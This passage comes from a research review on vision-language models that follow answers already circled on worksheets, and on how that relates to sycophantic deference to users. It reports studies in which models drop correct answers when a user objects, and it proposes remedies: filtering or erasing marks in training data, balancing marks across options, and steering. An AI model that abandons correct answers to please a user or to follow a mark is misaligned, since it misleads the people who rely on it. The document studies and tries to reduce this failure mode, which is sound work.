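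Giving way to a user in conversation was different. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, but the finished models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models abandoned correct answers at high rates, which seems to conflict with this. But their simulated users argued for another answer, sometimes with reasons and citations. Llama 3.1, the pretrained version of Tülu 3, abandoned correct answers 59.0% of the time in their test. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the same model switched about half the time when the user named another answer, so the two results are fairly consistent.

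### What these findings predict for marks

A mark resembles a claim in the prompt more than an objection in conversation, so Yao and colleagues' results suggest that marks should already influence a pretrained VLM. Finding this would be weaker evidence for the worksheet hypothesis than it appears, because the model could have learned from ordinary text that answers people state are usually right, and then applied this to circled answers.

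| Main source of mark-following | When it should appear | What should affect it most |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in ordinary text | Pretraining | How reliable the person who made the mark seems |
| Completed worksheets | Pretraining on images | Whether the mark resembles reliable ones in the training pages |
| Fine-tuning examples | Fine-tuning | Whether the example replies accept marked answers |
| Human ratings | Preference training | Whether the user seems to have made the mark |

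To distinguish the first two rows, researchers need to compare the effect of a mark with the effect of the same claim in words. If a circle pushes a pretrained VLM strongly toward an answer but a sentence stating that answer pushes it only slightly, the model probably learned something specific to marks. If the two pushes are similar, deference to claims in general may be enough to explain them.

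Just mentioning an option can also influence a model. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is X", which doesn't endorse X, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. A circle may also influence a model partly by singling out an option, which is another reason to include a control mark with no conventional meaning.

Changes in how strongly the models favor their top answer could hide the pattern. Post-training made that answer's typical lead over the next-best one two to twenty times as large. A VLM might therefore switch to marked answers less often after post-training, even if the marks influence it just as much.

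Researchers should also check the training history of the language model inside the VLM. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses Vicuna, a language model already fine-tuned on conversations. Such a model may have learned to defer to users before it saw any images, so a VLM that hasn't gone through preference training may still show its effects.

### Training on one behaviour and measuring the other

Li and colleagues tried three remedies for sycophancy: telling the model to be confident, fine-tuning it on 1,000 conversations about right and wrong opinions, and training it on 10,000 examples with direct preference optimisation, which compares pairs of replies. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5.

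| Version | Gives way to a wrong answer | Accepts a correct answer from the user | Corrects itself when not given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Instruction to be confident | 86.8% | 88.2% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 25.4% | 42.1% | 24.6% |
| Preference training | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The original model accepted nearly every answer from the user, right or wrong. Preference training made it ignore almost all of them, so a teacher who pointed out a mistake would usually be ignored too. InternVL-1.5 did better. Preference training reduced how often it gave way from 90.6% to 13.2%, and slightly increased how often it corrected itself without being given the answer, from 33.0% to 35.2%. Li and colleagues did not test whether either model also became less likely to follow marks.

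The answer is hard to guess because this kind of training can have unexpected effects. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the reply it had given to the real image over the one it had given to a black image. They hoped this would make it rely more on the image, but the share of black images for which it invented an answer rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

A direct test should start with a VLM that follows marks and defers to users' opinions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a reasonable candidate, but LLaVA-1.5 follows marks too little for any reduction to show. Researchers would train one copy to handle right and wrong user opinions on unmarked images. They would train a second on images with right and wrong marks but no opinions, and a third on the same questions with neither marks nor opinions. They would then test all three for both behaviours.

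| Possible relationship | After training against wrong opinions | After training against wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| A common tendency to defer | Follows marks less | Gives way to users less |
| Separate habits | No change in mark-following | No change in giving way to users |
| A trade-off between image and text | Follows marks more | Gives way to users more |

The last row follows from Li and colleagues' attention results. If a model learns to resist users by relying more on the image, it may also rely more on marks in the image.

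The test questions should use new subjects and new kinds of mark, so that any change isn't just due to familiarity with the training examples. Researchers should also check that the copy trained on marks can still say which option is circled. If it can't, it may have stopped following marks only because it can no longer detect them. They would need to repeat each kind of training several times, since two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

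Testing cases between a typed opinion and a circle would help. One of Yao and colleagues' suggestions reads "A note lying on the desk states the answer is X". Researchers could test a VLM with this sentence, with a photograph of such a note, and with the same answer circled on the worksheet. If training against users' opinions reduced the effect of the sentence but not the photograph, the improvement would be limited to typed text. If it reduced the effect of both but not the circle, the model would have learned to resist written claims in either form, but not marks.

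Researchers could also run the training in the opposite direction, teaching one copy of the model to accept users' typed answers and another to accept marked answers on worksheets. If the copy trained only on typed answers began to accept circled answers too, mark-following could arise without any completed worksheets in the training data.

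## Filtering or changing the training data

A developer who wants a VLM to stop following wrong marks could remove marked pages from its training data, erase the marks, or add pages on which the marks don't predict the answer. No published study appears to have tried any of these on completed worksheets and then measured how often the model follows marks, but researchers have tested similar changes on related problems.

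### Removing pages

T-MARS, the filter that Maini and colleagues designed, removes images that match their captions only because the caption's words appear in the picture. It has three steps:

1. A text detector finds the areas of each image that contain writing. It doesn't read the writing, which makes it about ten times cheaper than filters that do.
2. The filter paints over those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
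3. CLIP scores the painted image against the original caption, and the filter drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores.

The painted images serve only for scoring. The new model trains on the original images from the remaining pairs.

With a pool of 64 million LAION pairs and the same amount of computation, T-MARS raised a CLIP-style model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, from 20.4% to 25.8%. On DataComp, a contest for filtering methods, accuracy was 17.6% without filtering, 27.3% after keeping the pairs with the best ordinary CLIP scores, and 33.0% with T-MARS. Combining T-MARS with a second filter raised accuracy to 33.8%, which is the source of the 6.5-point gain reported in the paper's abstract.

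T-MARS would probably drop many completed worksheets. If it painted over the text of the "Fractions, Grade 4" page, only blank patches and perhaps the circle around C would remain, and neither resembles the caption. But a science worksheet might have a large drawing of a parrot, the word "parrot" circled below it, and a caption that mentions a parrot. The drawing would still match the caption after the text was painted over, so the page would stay in the training data with its circle. Worksheets with pictures, maps and diagrams are the most likely to pass the filter.

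The filter also removes many images that have nothing to do with marks. In the researchers' hand-sorted sample of 500 pairs, it dropped 95 of the 103 images that matched only through text, 50 of the 96 that matched through both text and picture, and 76 of the 234 that contained no text. It would treat a blank fractions worksheet much like a completed one. It could therefore make marked pages rarer without changing r, the share of marks that are right.

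A more precise filter could paint over only the mark and measure how much this changes a VLM's prediction of the recorded answer a:

reliance = log p(a | page) − log p(a | page without the mark).

A high value means the mark helps the model predict the answer, so the developer would drop the page. This filter works only if the scoring model already follows marks. It would also mostly drop pages whose marks agree with the recorded answer, and the remaining marks could then be wrong so often that the new model learns to avoid marked options.

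### What happened when researchers removed text

For *Parrot Captions*, Lin and colleagues removed all images with detectable text instead of rescoring them. They trained BLIP, an older model that can answer questions and write captions, on three sets of three million pairs and then fine-tuned each version for the tests in the table. The first two columns show accuracy, and the third shows similarity to human captions, where higher is better.

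| Training images | Questions about photographs | Questions about text in photographs | Captions for photographs with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.1% | 15.4% | 53.7 |
| No text | 71.2% | 13.7% | 41.5 |
| All with text | 68.9% | 19.1% | 92.1 |

Removing text barely affected the model's answers to ordinary questions but made it worse at reading. A vision-language model for schoolwork has to read well, so a developer would need to remove marked pages much more selectively.

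The researchers also trained a CLIP model on about 107 million text-free LAION pairs, which they had filtered further for quality and duplicates. When they tested it on pictures of single words, the average similarity between the picture and the word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. This is fairly good evidence that removing one kind of image can weaken a behavior that models learn from such images. The new model's ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, below OpenAI's 63.3% and OpenCLIP's 66.6%, but those models were trained on roughly four times and twenty times as much data, respectively.

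Another of their experiments suggests a simpler option. When the training images contained text but the captions didn't repeat it, a CLIP model reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% for a model trained on random images. When every word of the caption appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2%. The harm came mainly from captions that matched the text in the images. A circled answer may likewise do little harm if the accompanying text never gives the answer. A developer could keep the picture of the worksheet and remove the answer from the text the model is trained to predict.

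### Erasing the marks

Erasure removes only what somebody added to a page and keeps the rest. Early methods relied on the page's layout. In *Automatic Removal of Marginal Annotations in Printed Text Document*, Elboushaki, Hannane and colleagues (2014) removed handwritten notes from the margins of 50 documents with 89.0% accuracy and recovered the printed text with 97.7% accuracy. A circle around option B is harder to remove than a note in the margin because it touches the print.

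Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *EnsExam*, built a dataset for this harder problem from 545 photographed or scanned exam pages, each paired with a copy from which people had erased the handwriting. They trained a network to reproduce the erased copy, using a mask that estimates where the pen strokes are. The network outperformed earlier methods on these pages. According to SCUT-DLVCLab's *SCUT-EnsExam Release* (2023), the dataset has 430 pages for training and 115 for testing, and its licence permits only non-commercial research.

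Later work has often extracted the question as text instead of cleaning the image. For *MessToClean*, Tuo, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,472 photographs of exam papers from online education platforms, many covered in answers, grading marks and corrections. Their system finds each question and its figures, works out the reading order, and has a VLM transcribe the question and check the result against the image. With GPT-5, the system's transcriptions scored 90.3 out of 100 for similarity to the true question text, compared with 89.3 for GPT-5 alone.

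That score does not measure how well the system removes marks. If a model transcribed a long question perfectly but added a stray tick, its score would hardly fall. The system was also poor at recognising unreadable questions, with an F1 score of 40.2 out of 100 for GPT-5. A developer who used it to clean training data could add invented questions while removing real marks.

Deleting one colour is much simpler. It worked in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* because students could not use the graders' colours. On other worksheets it might delete a pupil's red writing along with the teacher's, and it would leave any circle drawn in black or blue ink.

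An eraser that targets one area would be more useful than one that removes all handwriting. *DeepEraser* (2024) describes a network that removes text from chosen regions and fills in the background. A similar tool for drawn marks would let a developer remove the circle around B but keep the pupil's working beside it.

Erased pages can also give researchers matched pairs, in which the question, paper and lighting are the same but only one copy is completed. However, erasing may leave traces, and a model could learn to recognise edited pages from them. *OTR* (2025) examined hand-edited photographs in an earlier text-removal dataset and found changes well outside the removed text, roughly equivalent to a 2.5% change in brightness across a tenth of the pixels. Researchers can avoid this problem by erasing every page and then pasting the original pen strokes back onto the pages that should have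 marks.

*A Dataset of Digitized Student Examination Papers, Answer Keys, and Manual Evaluations* already provides another kind of pair, the papers of 50 students before and after a teacher graded them, along with the answer key. Each paper has 20 multiple-choice questions, so there are 1,000 student choices to check. Checking them would give a value of r for this one exam, and the two versions could be used to test how a teacher's corrections change a model's answers.

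### Filters that may favour answer keys

Existing filters may make marked answers more reliable by accident. For the educational part of FinePDFs, Hugging Face had a large language model score about 300,000 samples on a scale from zero to five. Under its instructions, a document can earn the fourth point for substantial teaching content, "including exercises and solutions". The team then trained a smaller model to imitate the scores and kept the top 10% of documents in each language.

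The smaller model scored each document on its first 2,048 tokens. If the document was longer than 10,000 characters, the model also scored the last 2,048 tokens, and the document kept the higher score. Textbooks often print their solutions at the back, so this could raise the scores of documents with answer keys. Students' completed worksheets may score lower, because transcription software can garble their handwriting. Removing near-duplicates could discard more student work, since thirty pupils' copies of one worksheet have the same printed text.

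The earlier mixture of flawless answer keys and student work that is 70% right, in equal parts, had an r of 0.85. Suppose it contains 500 documents of each kind, and the filter keeps 20% of the keys but only 5% of the student work. Then 100 keys and 25 worksheets remain, and r rises to

(100 × 1 + 25 × 0.7)/125 = 0.94.

On the pupil's worksheet, this would take the model from a tie between B and D to choosing B.

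These rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the filter's effect on marked pages. The smaller model's input is only extracted text, which doesn't include circles or ticks. The effect on a VLM also depends on whether a developer later trains it on images of the selected pages. But developers have good reason to use such filters, because in Hugging Face's experiments this one improved benchmark scores more than three alternatives did.

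### What a model loses without marks

A model trained without completed worksheets may be bad at reading them. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models as graders on a mathematics entrance exam that engineering applicants in Belgium took in June 2026. The models assess each grading criterion separately and write feedback for each student, so they must read the student's work accurately. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, small mistakes in reading handwritten solutions caused larger problems in detailed grading.

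Removing whole pages also removes diagrams, notation and worked solutions that may not appear elsewhere in the training data in the same form. Erasing only the marks avoids most of this loss, but the model still gets less practice in recognising ticks, crossings-out and filled bubbles. Because people will keep uploading marked pages, it would be more useful to have a model that can read marks without assuming they are right than one trained without them.

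### Making marks uninformative

A developer can do this by showing the model the same question several times with a different option marked each time. Take the pupil's worksheet, where D is correct. One copy has A circled, and the others have B, C and D circled. The recorded answer is D on all four. Only one of the four marks is right, so r = 1/4. With K options, the same procedure gives r = 1/K, and the factor by which a mark should multiply the odds of an option becomes

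r(K − 1)/(1 − r) = (1/K)(K − 1)/((K − 1)/K) = 1.

On a four-option question that the model can't solve, guessing evenly gives an average loss of log 4, or about 1.39. If marks are right 85% of the time, a model that uses them well can lower this to about 0.59. If they are right only 25% of the time, a mark carries no information about the answer, so looking at it can't lower the loss and training no longer rewards copying it.

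Adding a few balanced questions to ordinary data isn't enough to reach this point. Suppose a developer has 1,000 marked questions with r = 0.85 and adds four copies each of 1,000 new questions. The total is 5,000 marks, of which 1,850 are right, so r falls only to 0.37. To reach 1/K by adding wrongly marked questions to n existing ones, the developer needs

n(rK − 1),

which is 2,400 in this case. Adding many more would make r lower than 0.25 and teach the model that a marked option is probably wrong. At r = 0.10, for example, a mark should cut an option's odds to a third.

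Without adding any pages, a developer can erase the original mark and draw a new one on a random option each time the page comes up in training. The developer should also vary the order of the options so that the model can't learn that a particular letter is usually right.

The balance has to hold for each kind of mark separately. If all the random marks are perfect digital circles, a model could learn to ignore those and still treat answers circled in pencil as correct. Moving real handwritten marks from one option to another would help prevent this.

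Balanced marks could also teach the model to ignore marks, which would make it useless for grading. The developer can guard against this by training it on two questions about each image: which option the pupil circled and which option is right. If the pupil circled B and the right answer is D, the model should answer B to the first question and D to the second. The marks on printed answer keys are worth trusting, so a developer could leave them correct and say in the text that the page is a key.

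### Saying who made the mark

Captions and transcriptions can also record a marked answer without presenting it as correct. The transcription instructions in *MathDoc* (2026), a benchmark of noisy exam papers, are a useful starting point. For a multiple-choice question, the model must copy the printed options and add a tag such as "[Answer: B]" only if it can see a handwritten mark. It must not work out the answer itself.

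This separates the pupil's mark from the printed text, but "Answer" could mean either the pupil's choice or the right one. A model trained on these transcriptions could learn from the tag that the circled option is correct, which is the habit the developer wants to prevent. "The pupil circled B; the correct option is D" would be much clearer.

*HANS* has some of the labels that such captions need. Each sample includes a transcription of the student's solution and the locations of erasures, crossings-out and overwriting. A developer could use these to write captions that distinguish a rejected answer from the final one. But the pages contain only open-ended problems, so a model can't learn about circled options from them.

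### Adding wrong answers

Lucy and colleagues suggest training models on students' errors in a way that teaches the models to understand mistakes without making them. They compare this to toxic language, which a model should be able to recognise but not produce. They did not test the idea on VLMs. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a VLM on erroneous student work and measured whether it still treated marked answers as correct.

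The closest results come from text-only models. Ross and Andreas generated examples of wrong reasoning, checking that each proposed misconception matched the wrong answer. Models trained on these examples got better at simulating students' answers, identifying the misconception behind an error, and writing plausible wrong options. A VLM with these skills might more easily recognise that a circled answer comes from a common mistake.

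Wrong answers in training can also affect a model's own problem-solving. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) compares two language models fine-tuned on 39,000 successful solutions with versions fine-tuned on 100,000 solutions that included failures.

| Model | Test | Successful solutions only | With failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K (school problems) | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| | MATH (competition problems) | 16.9% | 18.6% |
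| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K (school problems) | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| | MATH (competition problems) | 19.7% | 22.7% |

The wrong solutions did little harm to accuracy on the easier problems, and accuracy on the harder ones rose. But the second training set was more than twice as large, so the gain may have come from its size. These results give no reason to expect that a moderate number of wrong solutions will badly damage a model's ability to do mathematics.

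### Changing the model after training

Some methods alter the model's internal state while it answers instead of changing the training data. Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested one of these in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, on a problem similar to mark-following. They gave six open VLMs an image, a multiple-choice question and a short text that contradicted the image and supported one wrong option without naming it. For a photograph of boys building something in the sand, the text described two boys wrestling, which supported the option "fighting".

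When misleading text supported a wrong option, the models chose that option on 14% to 64% of questions across four datasets. This text lowered accuracy more than irrelevant text or text that contradicted the image without favouring an option. The researchers call the effect option-redirecting bias. A circle around a wrong answer also favours one option, but it is part of the image and doesn't describe anything.

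Their remedy, called steering, has two stages. In the first, the researchers use 15 to 50 example questions to find how the model's internal state differs between right and wrong answers, and between clear and partly hidden images. They then shift the state slightly in the better direction on every question. The second stage depends on the question. It finds the image patches most relevant to the question and moves the model's representation of the text towards them:

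new text state = old text state + β × (average of relevant patches − last state of the misleading text).

The researchers set β between 0.2 and 0.6.

Together, the two stages raised accuracy by an average of 7.0 points when the text was misleading and lowered it by 1.3 points when the text was accurate. Nearly all of the gain came from the second stage, since the first alone raised accuracy with misleading text by only 0.2 points. On science questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong option supported by the text in 43.8% of cases, down from 59.0% but still high. The researchers tuned the settings for each model and dataset, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

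Applying this method unchanged to worksheets could make a model rely more on the marks, because it makes the text follow the image more closely and the image patches most relevant to the question may include the circle around an answer. Researchers would need a different direction, such as the average difference between a model's internal states on marked and blank copies of the same page. Subtracting it might weaken the influence of marks, but it might also stop the model from detecting them.

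Steering also requires access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial models don't have. They can instead ask a model to transcribe only the printed question, check the transcription, and have the model solve the question from that text in a new conversation, where the circled answer can't influence it. This fails if the question depends on a diagram that the text can't describe well.

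### Training matched models

An experiment on the data could test both the remedies and the worksheet hypothesis. Researchers would take a large set of completed multiple-choice pages with known answers and erase all the marks. They would then make three versions of the training data: one with the original pen strokes pasted back in place, one left unmarked, and one with the strokes pasted onto each option equally often. In all three versions, the recorded answer would be the correct one.

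They would train several models on each version and test them on new questions with one option already marked. The table shows how strongly the models should follow wrong marks, assuming four options per question.

| Training pages | r | If completed worksheets teach mark-following | If the habit comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks kept | 0.85, for example | More than with blank pages | About the same as with blank pages |
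| Marks erased | No marks | Baseline | Baseline |
| Marks balanced | 0.25 | Same as baseline or less | Same as baseline or less |

The blank version is essential. If models trained on kept marks followed wrong marks more than models trained on balanced ones, the balanced pages might only have weakened a habit that came from somewhere else. If they also followed wrong marks more than models trained on blank pages, that would show that the completed worksheets themselves strengthened the habit. Comparing balanced with blank pages would show whether balancing reduces the habit, whatever its source.

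Fine-tuning an existing VLM would take little compute, but the model may already follow marks. The experiment could then show that completed worksheets can strengthen this tendency, but not that they created it. To study its origin, researchers would have to start from a language model and an image encoder and control all the image data from the beginning. Even then, an encoder taken from CLIP would already be sensitive to circles.

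Erasing marks from later training data may do little for a model that already follows them. Maini and colleagues removed images before training began, whereas later training on clean images barely helped Palepu and Beam's X-ray classifier. Balanced marks are a more promising remedy than clean pages because training on them would penalise a VLM each time it copied a wrong mark.

Researchers should repeat the experiment with different shares of marked pages, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the training data. They could infer little about ordinary web data from a strong effect at 1% if it disappeared at 0.01%. They should also train on one kind of mark and test on another, to see whether the models learn a general rule.

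Each model should also take three other tests. One would measure its accuracy on unmarked questions, and another would check whether it can still identify the circled option. The third would use unmarked solutions with errors, because balanced pages contain more wrong answers than pages with the original marks and could make a model more likely to treat completed work as wrong in general.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of test questions, which are easy to produce. Suppose the rate at which models follow wrong marks has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs on the same data. Researchers would need about three runs per version of the data for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about seven for a 5-point difference. With three versions, they would have to train 9 or 21 models for each share of marked pages they test.
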